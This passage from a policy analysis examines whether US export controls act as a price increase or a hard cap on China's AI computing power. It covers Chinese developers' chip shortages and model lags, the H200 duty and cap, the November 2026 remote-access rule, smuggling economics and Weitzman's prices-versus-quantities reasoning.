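These limits are consistent with a ceiling, but an unrestricted company may impose them too. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid version of ChatGPT for about a month in late 2023, when it could legally buy any chip on the market. Any developer needs time to install thousands of servers. Zhipu and Moonshot could also have raised prices until demand matched their capacity, but they may have preferred a waiting list to keep customers who could easily switch to a rival. A pause of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, and one lasting many months at a company with money to spend would be much stronger.

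Tencent reported no such difficulty. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the new American rule had not affected its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. Ganglani quotes Mitchell as saying that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do this work. He attributed this to compact models such as Hy4 flash and to software that, over the previous year, had greatly increased the amount of text each Chinese chip could process.

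The contrast between Tencent and Moonshot has more to do with who owns data centres than with national supply. Kok and colleagues cite a Maybank analyst who expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in competition for scarce chips because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. A start-up can therefore face a hard cap on computing power while a larger competitor in the same city only pays more.

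### Delays to new models

Tencent was less confident about training. It had released a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网, but in November it said the next one would take longer. Lau said the shortage "sets everyone back in China."

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who said the company usually left six months between major models and expected this to become a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. If a new model takes a fixed amount of computing, doubling the time implies that Moonshot would lose half its computing power. That is more than the roughly 30% of computing power that Chinese firms got from foreign data centres, but a start-up with few chips of its own probably rents more than average.

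If the controls acted only as a price increase, Moonshot could avoid such a delay by paying more. As late as July, it apparently expected to get more chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes its efforts to secure more of Nvidia's newest chips for a model much larger than K3. K4 would appear around January 2027 at the usual interval between models, or in July 2027 if the interval doubled. The forecast assumes a complete loss of foreign computing, but the November rule allows licences.

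Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but the release was already delayed before the November chip rule. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American developers' safeguards against the distillation of their models. The rule could push the release back further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Because the safeguards and the rule affected Z.ai at nearly the same time, the release date alone won't be enough to determine how much each contributed to the delay.

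Release dates can also hide a shortage, because a developer short of chips can keep to its schedule by building smaller models or improving old ones. The number of releases may then hold steady while large new models become rarer. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

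### Companies' reasons to exaggerate

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate the shortage. A developer whose model is late can blame the foreign ban, and one that uses smuggled chips has good reason to say that it owns few. The Asia Society treats Chinese executives' complaints about computing power as an admission that the controls work, but executives might also complain because they hope to get the controls lifted.

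Optimism about Chinese chips is no more reliable, because the Chinese government wants companies to use them and Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's current chips can support the training of extremely large models. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), which covers the same call, reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027. Reports also differ on when Alibaba will invest most heavily. Yicai Global reports that this period is nearly over, while 饶 reports that it will come in 2027 and early 2028.

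Statements on earnings calls still deserve more weight than remarks by unnamed insiders, because a listed company risks penalties if it misleads investors. Tencent's warning is also fairly credible because it was bad news about the company's own product. But even an honest executive doesn't know how quickly the company would have released its next model without the controls.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

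Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems. Analysts usually measure how long ago the best American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Because models have different strengths, the answer depends on how analysts combine many tests into one number.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index treats each test like an exam question of a certain difficulty. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

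where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *k* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from many models and tests, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and a hard test reveals more about a strong model than an easy one.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) applied this index to Kimi K3 and compared the result with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and AI agent tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks. The latest figure, in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), uses another measure, the Progress Index.

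| Source and date | Chinese models | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind one closed American model |

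The last two rows probably make the gap look too small, because Moonshot's models do best at coding and agent tasks, and developers can train for well-known tests. K3.1 Pro matched one closed model but was 11 to 12 points behind the best ones on the Artificial Analysis index. By contrast, Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index. But a percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and it shrinks automatically as the best models approach full marks.

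The gap is also much wider in some fields than in others. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart found K3 well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 also did worse than an OpenAI model from seven months earlier on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

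None of these figures shows the lag growing steadily up to mid-2026. On Epoch AI's index, K3 lagged slightly less than the average leading Chinese model since 2023. The closest evidence of a widening gap is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the lag for these models had risen to four months, from the three that Epoch AI found in October 2025. That one-month increase is too small to mean much.

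The index can't measure a slow change precisely. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. Leading American developers gained 14 to 18 points a year, so that range covers about three months of progress. If both sides used the same algorithms, a ceiling that let Chinese computing power double each year while the leaders' quadrupled would increase China's lag by about three months a year. One year of added lag would be too small to detect from one model's score, but three years of it should be visible.

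Trends for individual companies are also inconclusive. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Anthropic 18.1, excluding Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview. At those rates, Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow by nearly three months each year (1 − 13.8/18.1 years). Moonshot's lag behind OpenAI would hardly change, and Z.ai's lag behind OpenAI would shrink.

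The table may understate the lag because it compares only models that people can use, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest ones for legal and safety reasons. The lag is longer when measured against the best American model known to exist. By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot and Z.ai would match April 2026's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release, and the trend for China as a whole implies 11 months.

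On balance, the record up to mid-2026 fits a price increase better than a hard cap, because Chinese developers' lag varies but doesn't keep growing. They may still have faced a hard cap and made up for it by other means. K3 came out four months before the United States restricted remote access, so its score can't show what that rule did.

### Efficient training and its reply

Critics of the controls think Chinese developers made up for missing chips with better engineering. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity forced them to find efficient training methods that American companies, with plenty of chips, had less reason to look for. It predicts that China will be especially strong once it can combine these methods with its own advanced chips. The argument depends on DeepSeek's account of how little computing power its models needed,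 which Brookings acknowledges is open to doubt.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines an earlier example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which was the largest open model of its type when it was released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Tencent used a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It also used 16-bit numbers in place of longer ones, software that divides the model among many chips, and a way for chips to exchange data without going through the server's main processor.

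Two details weaken the example. Tencent's published code shows that the company used Nvidia data-centre chips from the A100 generation or later, but not whether they were H20s or banned H100s. The only evidence that they were H20s is Tencent's own claim, and Tencent had an obvious reason to name a legal chip. Gupta and colleagues also put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but in 16-bit arithmetic it reaches only about 15%. Training on weak chips works, but it costs far more than the paper implies, and developers must be able to buy the chips in large numbers.

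Efficient methods also help developers with more chips. If the leaders have five times as much computing power and a new method halves the amount needed for a given result, both sides can do twice as much and the ratio is still five. Most of the methods in Tencent's case came from American companies. Microsoft wrote the software for dividing the model, Google introduced the 16-bit format, and Nvidia developed the direct exchange of data. DeepSeek has published many of its own methods, so American developers can use them, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret.

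In The Cipher Brief, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security describes two trends that explain why each side can point to successes. The computing power needed for the most advanced models keeps rising, while the amount needed to reach any particular level keeps falling. Chinese developers can therefore match last year's American models with relatively little computing power, but they cannot lead. Sanders expects China to remain a fast follower if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. He supports the controls but describes their effect as "a large differential cost", which treats them as a price increase rather than a hard cap.

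An efficiency gain can still narrow the gap if it mainly helps the side with worse equipment. DeepSeek's workaround for the slow links between its H800 chips was of little use to a company with H100s. But such gains can recover only the performance lost to a particular handicap, so they end once the links work well enough.

Distillation narrows the gap more directly, because the follower benefits from computing that another company paid for. scaling01 notes that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one possible reason. Followers also know which approaches work, and the comparison may flatter Chinese developers because scaling01 looked only at the most successful ones. If distillation explains much of the faster improvement, the lag up to mid-2026 understates the chip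 shortage. Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation has become less available as a substitute for chips.

K3 is almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4 and was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it. Moonshot evidently had access to a lot of computing power in the first half of 2026, so K3 isn't an example of a strong model built with little computing power. It is better evidence that the controls leaked than that chips don't matter.

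### Research experiments

A chip shortage may do the most damage to experiments, because a developer with too few chips has strong reasons to protect its paying customers and its next release first. Outsiders can't see this damage, since companies don't announce the experiments they didn't run. They are more likely to notice a closed waiting list, which affects subscribers, or a late model, which investors ask about.

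The November rule is likely to add to this pressure. According to 凤凰网, Chinese companies had usually trained models on foreign chips and run the finished models on Chinese ones. Losing rented Nvidia chips therefore hurts training and research more than it hurts customers, which fits what Tencent said about its own business. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba has begun training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips and will give model development priority for the best of them. But T-Head's next chip, which has three times the computing power of the current one, won't enter mass production until early 2027.

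AI can recover some of the lost research by writing low-level programs that make chips run faster, which allows more experiments on the same chips. K3 was about as good at this as Anthropic's Fable 5, according to scaling01. But American researchers have equally good tools and more chips to use them on. Any experiments that Chinese developers gave up in late 2026 would have gone into models due in 2027 or later, so the lag measured in December 2026 doesn't yet reflect their loss.

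## Do existing US rules raise the price of computing power or cap its quantity?

Most American chip rules don't limit China's total computing power. They restrict the quality of each chip, charge for access or block one source of supply. Only two rules have capped chip volumes. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 would have let Chinese companies buy several times as many chips as Beijing allowed in.

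The table classifies each rule by whether a buyer can get more computing power by paying more. It relies on the text of each rule as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the White House wrote it. Many thresholds are in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 and a B200 36,000.

| Rule | What it restricts | Threshold | Effect as written | How a buyer can respond |
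|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022 and 2023 | Performance of each chip | 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 for the densest chips | Wedge | Buy more of the weaker chips |
| Equipment controls, from 2022 | Machines for making advanced chips | Lists of machine types | Lower Chinese output | Use older or unlisted machines |
| Memory controls, December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Lower Chinese output | Stockpile, or use slower memory |
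| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Total chips for most countries | About 790 million TPP per country up to 2027 | Ceiling | Split orders among countries and small buyers |
| H20 revenue share, summer 2025 | The seller's proceeds | 15% | Wedge | Pay more |
| H200 duty, January 2026 | Import value of each chip | 25% | Wedge | Pay more |
| H200 cap, January 2026 | Total exports of each product | Half of American shipments | Ceiling | Turn to other products and sources |
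| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres with Chinese customers | 12 million TPP per site | Depends on licences | Use small sites, exempt services or American data centres |

The performance limits do not restrict the number of chips. The orders that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed for RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which need no licence, give an idea of how much the limits raise the price of computing power. If a card has a quarter of an H100's speed, they were paying about $47,000 per H100-equivalent. That is more than 50% above an illustrative world price of $30,000 per chip, before counting the extra servers and electricity. The gap also grows as chips not bound by the limits improve. A chip just under 4,800 TPP has 30% of an H100's TPP but only 13% of a B200's.

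BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the tighter limits as a way to keep China from modernising its military. Raising the price of chips is poorly suited to that aim, because a military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can probably afford several times the normal price, while a company that needs a few hundred thousand may not be able to.

Equipment and memory controls target Chinese production, so their effect depends on how long chipmakers have to adapt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in 2023 BIS added more types of machine to the controls and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced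 the memory controls, with a threshold that covered every kind of high-bandwidth memory then in production. Huawei's stockpile and its chip with slower memory have delayed the effect, but probably by no more than a year or two.

According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix now receive annual licences for shipments of chipmaking tools to their factories in China, in place of a standing permission. The licences don't limit the factories' output, but Washington can reconsider them every year.

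BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came closest to a worldwide ceiling. It would have allowed most countries outside a group of close allies roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years. China got no allocation, but the caps on other countries mattered to it because Chinese companies rent chips in those countries and smuggle chips through them. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand together would have been allowed about 150,000 H100s, plus whatever approved cloud companies installed there. By comparison, Chinese companies were using about a million H100-equivalents abroad by early 2026. But orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year didn't count against a country's allocation, so a determined customer could have avoided the cap by buying through dozens of small companies.

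### The 25% charge on the H200

The United States collects the charge by controlling the chips' route. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. As Covington explains, chips shipped to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, meaning officials normally refuse. An H200 for China therefore has to enter the United States first, where the importer pays 25% of its value. An independent American laboratory tests samples before the shipment leaves. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the duty falls largely on chips passing through the country. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists profit from sales to China among the government's aims.

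A revenue share requires a larger price increase than a duty of the same percentage. A seller that hands over 25% of its revenue has to raise its price by a third to keep the same amount per chip, while a 25% duty on the original price requires a rise of only 25%. The 15% revenue share on the H20 requires a rise of 17.6%.

These figures hold only if the seller passes on the whole charge, which Nvidia might not do. Suppose that an H200 costs $7,500 to make, that Nvidia's most profitable price in China is $30,000, and that demand falls linearly as the price rises. If the government takes 25% of revenue, the most profitable price rises only 4%, to $31,250, and most of the charge comes out of Nvidia's profit. But if another customer would pay $30,000 for the same chip, Nvidia has no reason to accept less than that from a Chinese buyer after the charge, so the Chinese price has to reach $40,000.

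The export rule makes the small increase more likely, because the seller must certify that exports won't delay any American order. Legal sales to China should therefore happen mainly when Nvidia has chips to spare, unless customers in third countries want them. The seller must also certify that the exports won't divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The H200 and the B200 use closely related TSMC processes, so while those production lines are full, a strict official could refuse almost any order that required new H200s, regardless of the charge or the cap.

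### Why nobody agrees on the size of the cap

The January rule limits exports to China relative to US shipments and sets no fixed number of chips. For each product, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows the total processing performance (TPP) exported to China to be no more than 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the product's first US shipment to the date of the licence application.

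Estimates of what this permits range from about 890,000 to 2 million chips. The lower number would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, and the higher number would provide more than all the AI computing power in China at the start of that year. The two estimates imply American shipments of 1.78 million and 4 million chips. Sellers give the actual shipment figure to the bureau with their applications, so outsiders have to guess it, and reasonable guesses can differ widely.

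Different assumptions about where chips are installed could alone explain the whole range of estimates. A chip that an American company installs in Ireland doesn't raise the cap on sales to China. If Nvidia had sold 4 million H200s worldwide, an analyst who assumed all of them were in the United States would estimate a cap of 2 million for China, while one who assumed 45% were there would estimate 900,000.

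Which products are eligible matters about as much. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the older H100 also qualifies and has its own allowance. If the 2.21 million H100s that CSIS projected for the leading American laboratories were all in the United States, that allowance would be another 1.1 million chips, provided Nvidia could still supply them.

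The wording also leaves some doubt about whether past sales of other chips count toward the cap. One clause refers to the total TPP of advanced chips exported to China, without restricting it to the product in the application. If the clause covers all advanced chips, which is the less natural reading, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China has already bought would reduce the number of H200s allowed by about 225,000.

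A chip that Nvidia makes only for China gets no allowance, because the allowance is half of the chip's US sales, which are zero. The rule also excludes products that were not on sale in the United States when it took effect. As a result, the H200 is easier to export to China than the much weaker H20, and Nvidia can't repeat its earlier practice of designing a new chip just below the limit.

### A cap that grows with American sales

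Because the count is cumulative, the cap can't fall, and unused allowance carries over. Much of the allowance existed on the first day because American customers had been buying H200s since 2024. Every two further chips sold in the United States allow one more for China. If American customers bought another 400,000, the cap would rise by 200,000 without any new decision by the US government.

Nvidia can influence this number. If an H200 earns the company $20,000 more in China than elsewhere and the cap is holding back sales, each additional American sale is worth an extra $10,000. Nvidia could then discount the chip in the US to raise the number it can export.

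The growth should fade as American customers move to newer chips, which exceed the performance limits. The January cap therefore protects a proportional lead only within one product line. China's allowance of H200s could stop growing while the American stock of better chips multiplies, so the cap would become tighter relative to American computing power without falling. The cap also doesn't account for Chinese production. The bureau says one aim of the conditions is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, but limiting sales of one chip can't ensure that.

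### When the charge or the cap binds

Beijing's approval adds a third limit to the charge and the cap, and the tightest of the three determines how many chips China gets. If A is the number of chips that Chinese buyers would take at $30,000, K is the American cap and B is the number that Beijing admits, then

chips sold = min(A/1.25, K, B).

This assumes that sellers pass on the full 25% and, as before, that buyers spend a fixed total whatever a chip costs. The table leaves out Beijing's limit to show what the American rule would do by itself.

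| Demand at $30,000 | Result with a cap of 890,000 | Result with a cap of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 800,000 at $37,500 | 800,000 at $37,500 |
| 2 million | 890,000 at about $67,000 | 1.6 million at $37,500 |
| 4 million | 890,000 at about $135,000 | 2 million at $60,000 |

If demand is 1 million, the rule acts as a price increase under either estimate. If demand is 2 million, it acts as a hard cap under the low estimate and a price increase under the high one. Which model fits can therefore depend on a sales figure that outsiders can't see.

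In practice, Beijing's limit restricted H200 imports before the American cap did. Two days before the American rule took effect, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was already describing China as rejecting the H200. If only about 100,000 chips entered China, neither the American charge nor the cap determined the quantity, and a 10% charge would probably have led to the same number as a 40% charge.

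The chips stuck in Hong Kong may still count against the cap, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the reported 600,000 are there and another 100,000 have reached the mainland, exporters have used almost four fifths of an allowance of 890,000. Chinese developers could then buy only about 190,000 more under the cap if Beijing reversed its position on new orders.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

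Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it could not lawfully import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which concluded that export rules didn't cover providing computing power through a cloud. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. The new rule instead regulates the supply of chips to the data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

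That threshold equals about 750 H100s or 333 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take almost four months to perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. In 90 days they could complete about 0.5% of a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. So Chinese customers can still rent enough computing power for research and modest models at a site below the threshold.

They could try to combine many such sites, but renting 100,000 H100s in blocks of 750 would take about 133 data centres. That is inconvenient but conceivable for a company that only wants to run finished models. Training is harder because, according to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that trained a single model together would probably meet that definition, though this is less clear if they used a method that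 exchanges data only occasionally. The rule therefore looks more like a price increase for running models and a cap on training them. This matches the rule's purpose, since BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names training advanced models as the activity BIS wants to hinder.

A separate provision closes much of this route in South-east Asia. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however small the order. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. They still need a licence if they serve Chinese customers above the 12 million threshold.

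Chinese companies could also take advantage of the exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. ByteDance, for example, could run more of its recommendations on chips abroad and use the chips this frees in China for AI models. The gain depends on how many of the chips now running recommendations in China are suitable for AI models, and on Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad.

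Existing rentals also continue for a while, because data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions" under the rule. This is a severe penalty for an operator that plans to keep buying American chips. An operator that has all the chips it needs might prefer to keep its Chinese tenants and charge them more, in which case the rule would act as a price increase on that part of the stock.

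Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that these companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country. If American operators were willing to sell them large amounts of computing power, this could become the legal source whose supply responds most to price.

The rule also restricts the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips in foreign factories. These factories must presume that an advanced processor needs a licence, and chip designers in countries that face licence requirements now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This should make it harder to buy TSMC wafers through a front company, as Huawei did.

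Whether this becomes a lasting cap depends on licensing decisions that officials had barely begun to make by early December. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the administration issued the rule just as Trump was leaving to meet President Xi Jinping, so it may become part of a wider bargain. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main issues.

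### Leaky bans and absent sellers

A ban caps quantity only if people obey it or the authorities stop most of those who don't. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, but the requirement became unclear in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes this as a year-long opening and reports that nobody knows how many chips went through it. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place all along. A seller that had read it differently could have treated a subsidiary in Malaysia as an ordinary customer and charged it the usual price. BIS guidance in May 2026 ended the ambiguity for new sales but let genuine data centre operators keep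 using the chips they already had.

Smuggling turns a ban into a price increase whose size depends on the risk of seizure. If the authorities seize a share *q* of all shipments, a smuggler has to sell the rest for at least 1/(1 − *q*) times their cost to break even. Seizing half the shipments therefore raises the price as much as a 100% charge would, and buyers who pay it can have as many chips as they like. In December, the asking price for a B300 server in Shenzhen was about 5.5 times the American price. At that price, a smuggler could lose 82% of shipments and still recover the cost of the hardware. Actual losses are probably much lower, so if buyers really pay that price, something other than the risk of seizure must be limiting supply.

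A rule that would otherwise raise the price of chips can become a cap on their quantity when sellers leave a market that the law still allows them to serve. After the November rule, a Malaysian data centre could apply for a licence, but Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro had reportedly halted deliveries in South-east Asia, even of servers already on order. If the data centre's supplier won't deliver, a Chinese tenant can't get new chips there even by offering double the rent.

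Nvidia loses little by withdrawing while customers elsewhere will buy the same chips at the same price, and staying has become riskier. The rule applies when a buyer later changes how it uses the chips, and it has no exemption for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster adds that the bureau's claims about whether some earlier data centre deals were legal are open to dispute. Governments also have reason to be cautious, because the United States threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

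Nvidia said in November that it had also stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. The 25% duty still exists, but a buyer can't get a chip by offering to pay it. This kind of cap can end quickly, though, because a seller with chips in stock can resume shipping within weeks of getting a clear licence.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit legal power over remote access, so it would no longer have to work through the supply of chips. Introl reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation. The bill contains no volume cap, and its effect would depend on the rules the bureau then wrote. The largest change would come if those rules covered Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

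The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. It would have little effect on the number of chips China can make in 2027, because the relevant factories already have most of their machines. Its effect would come towards the end of the decade, when extra spending could otherwise increase Chinese chip production much more than it can now.

As introduced in the Senate in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Chips would cost no more abroad, but smugglers would have to defeat the verification or find insiders willing to ignore it. The law would raise the price of smuggled chips if every smuggler could do this for a fixed sum per chip, but it would come closer to capping their number if only a few smugglers could.

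## When should a government prefer a cap to a charge?

A government that can't predict demand should prefer a cap if each additional chip does much more harm than the last, and a charge if each does about the same harm. Weitzman worked out this rule in 1974 for planners in general, and economists have since applied it mainly to pollution. By the same reasoning, the case for a cap is stronger when the chips are bound for a rival country, provided that the exporting country collects the extra money buyers pay because chips are scarce.

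### Weitzman's formula and a chip version

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a planner who wants some amount of a good, such as clean air, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost to produce. The planner can order a fixed quantity, or it can name a price and let producers decide how much to supply. The advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

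σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and measures how far that cost may differ from the planner's estimate. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast it rises as output grows. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit is worth less than the one before. If marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises, B″ + C″ is negative, so Δ is negative and the quantity is better.

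With export controls, the good is restriction. Its benefit is the harm avoided, and its cost is the value of the exports given up. Suppose that one more unit of exports is worth 4 + θ − *q* beyond what it costs to make, where *q* is the amount exported. Demand is equally likely to turn out strong (θ = +1) or weak (θ = −1). One more unit also does harm of *hq*. In the formula, σ² and C″ are then 1 and B″ is −*h*, so Δ = (1 − *h*)/2.

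If *h* is 3, the best cap is 1 unit, where the expected value of one more unit equals the harm it would do (4 − 1 = 3 × 1). The best charge is 3, which equals that harm. Buyers who face this charge take 2 units if demand is strong and none if it is weak. Two units are worth 8 and do harm of 6, for a net value of 2, so the charge yields an average net value of 1. The cap yields an average of 3.5 in value and 1.5 in harm, for a net value of 2.

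| Harm | Best cap | Best charge | Exports under the charge | Net value of cap | Net value of charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steeply (*h* = 3) | 1 | 3 | 0 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rises gently (*h* = 1/3) | 3 | 1 | 2 or 4 | 6 | 6.33 |

The advantage of a charge is that buyers take more chips when chips are worth more. But the quantity then varies, and when harm rises steeply, one extra unit adds more harm than one fewer unit avoids. The cap is better by 1 in the first row, and the charge is better by 1/3 in the second.

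The result also depends on how strongly buyers react to price. With *h* at 1, the cap and the charge are equally good. If buyers are twice as responsive, so that the value of a further unit falls half as fast, the cap is better by 1, because the same surprise in demand moves the quantity twice as far under a charge. Uncertainty about buyers' responsiveness also favors the cap. If their response is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the government expects, the cap is better by 1/8 in the case where the two were equal. Nobody has measured this response for Chinese developers.

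Weitzman finds that uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless harm and demand move together. For chips they probably do, because a new AI method that makes chips more profitable may also make them more dangerous in a rival's hands. Suppose *h* is 1/3, and strong demand raises the harm of one more unit by a half while weak demand lowers it by a half. The charge's advantage of 1/3 then becomes a disadvantage of 1/6, because it lets through the most chips when demand is strong, which is also when an extra chip does the most harm.

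### Where the harm might rise sharply

A cap suits cases where crossing a threshold does serious damage. Weitzman's examples are the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence.

One possible limit is the number of chips a developer needs to train one leading model. The harm from additional chips could rise quickly around that number and more slowly after it. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200s for 90 days, or about 16,000 for nine months, which is about the longest run worth doing.

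Running finished models has no such minimum. Twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies, whether the copies write software or look for weaknesses in computer networks, so the harm probably rises fairly evenly with the number of chips. Weitzman's rule therefore favours a cap on large training clusters and a charge on computing power for running models. A chip like the H200 can do both jobs, so a seller can't easily apply a different rule to each.

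### When the buyer is a rival

Weitzman's planner counts everybody's gains equally. The US government has little reason to count the gains of Chinese developers, and may even see them as a loss. Suppose it gives them a weight of *w*, and the American side collects the whole price gap under either policy. In the chip example, the charge's advantage is then

Δ = (*w* − *h*)/2.

Setting *w* to 1 gives the original result. With *w* at 0, the cap is better whenever harm rises at all, and a negative *w* makes the case for it stronger. For example, when *w* is 0 and harm rises gently (*h* = 1/3), the cap is better by 1/6. The charge's advantage came from letting buyers profit more when demand is strong, but a government with *w* at 0 doesn't value their profit. It expects the same revenue from a charge as from a cap that allows the same average exports.

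The assumption about who collects the price gap matters more than the choice between a cap and a charge. With *w* at 0 and *h* at 1/3, the best cap falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the price gap on those exports is worth about 3.9. If smugglers or Chinese dealers collect that money, the United States gives up about 3.9 to gain 1/6.

American sellers' losses count too. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, describe export controls as a tax on the companies that keep the United States ahead. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by over $150 billion. They recommend combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries, so that companies have less reason to lobby for exemptions. They accept that, in the short run, chipmakers can sell everything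 they produce, but argue that a smaller future market still discourages research.

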